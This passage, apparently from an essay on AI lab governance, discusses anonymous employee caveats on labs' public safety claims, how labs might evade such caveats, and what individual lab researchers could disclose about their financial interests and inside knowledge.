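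This suggests that the easiest way to cheat is to make sure few people know. A lab could also mark only safe statements, or word them so loosely that nobody can contradict them. "We test our models rigorously" would probably never attract a caveat. And if only three people know that the test became easier, a manager who reads the caveat has three suspects, even if the software hides names well.

Caveats can also be false. If a lab has 5,000 employees and one in 500 will object to any statement out of spite or confusion, every marked statement will collect ten caveats, and readers will soon ignore them. Employees might also reveal real secrets. Somebody would have to screen the caveats, and a screener who answered to the lab might remove the embarrassing ones. An outside evaluator could instead check that each author works at the lab, ask for evidence in private, and publish how many caveats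 she had rejected and why. Readers would have to trust her, but about much less than if she had written the whole assessment.

No frontier lab seems to have tried Christiano's scheme. Anthropic's staff can report breaches of its scaling policy anonymously, but those reports don't appear beside the company's public claims. At OpenAI, according to NPR, assessors who learn something informally can ask the company for a statement about it. This gives them something they can cite, though OpenAI writes it. The Anthropic employees who publicly agreed with Coxon came closer to what Christiano had in mind, but they had no protection. A scheme like his would matter most to people who can't take that risk.

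### What one employee can disclose

The researcher doesn't need to wait for her lab to adopt any of this. She could keep a short public page, linked from her profile, where she says whether she owns shares in the lab or its competitors, whether anyone at work approves her posts, and which subjects she never discusses. If true, she could add that she has signed nothing that stops her from criticising her employer. She should put the page up before she has anything awkward to hide, as some LessWrong users did with their canaries.

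The details of a financial disclosure matter. "I gave up my equity" and "I still own equity in a competitor" were both true of Coxon, and anyone who heard only one would have misjudged his interests. "I have a financial interest in AI" would cover both but is too vague to help much. A speaker needn't publish the amount, though it would be useful to know whether the shares are a small part of their savings or nearly all of them.

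It is harder for a lab employee to be open about inside knowledge. If she publishes a worried post, she might want to add, "This isn't a hint about any unreleased model." That would be a lie if a test of such a model is what worried her. If she adds the sentence only when it is true, readers can infer the secret when she leaves it out. She could instead say on her page that her opinions may draw on things she can't discuss, and that she won't say which ones do. Readers would then know that any post might be based on secret evidence, but not whether this one was.

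Or she could promise to post only opinions she can defend from public evidence, and to give that evidence each time. Readers could then judge her argument without caring where she works. This promise would be hard to keep because she can't forget the test, which will probably make the public evidence look stronger to her than it did before. She could ask herself whether she would have written the same post a month ago. If not, and nothing published since then explains the change, she should probably not post it and instead take her worry to someone who is allowed to hear about the test.
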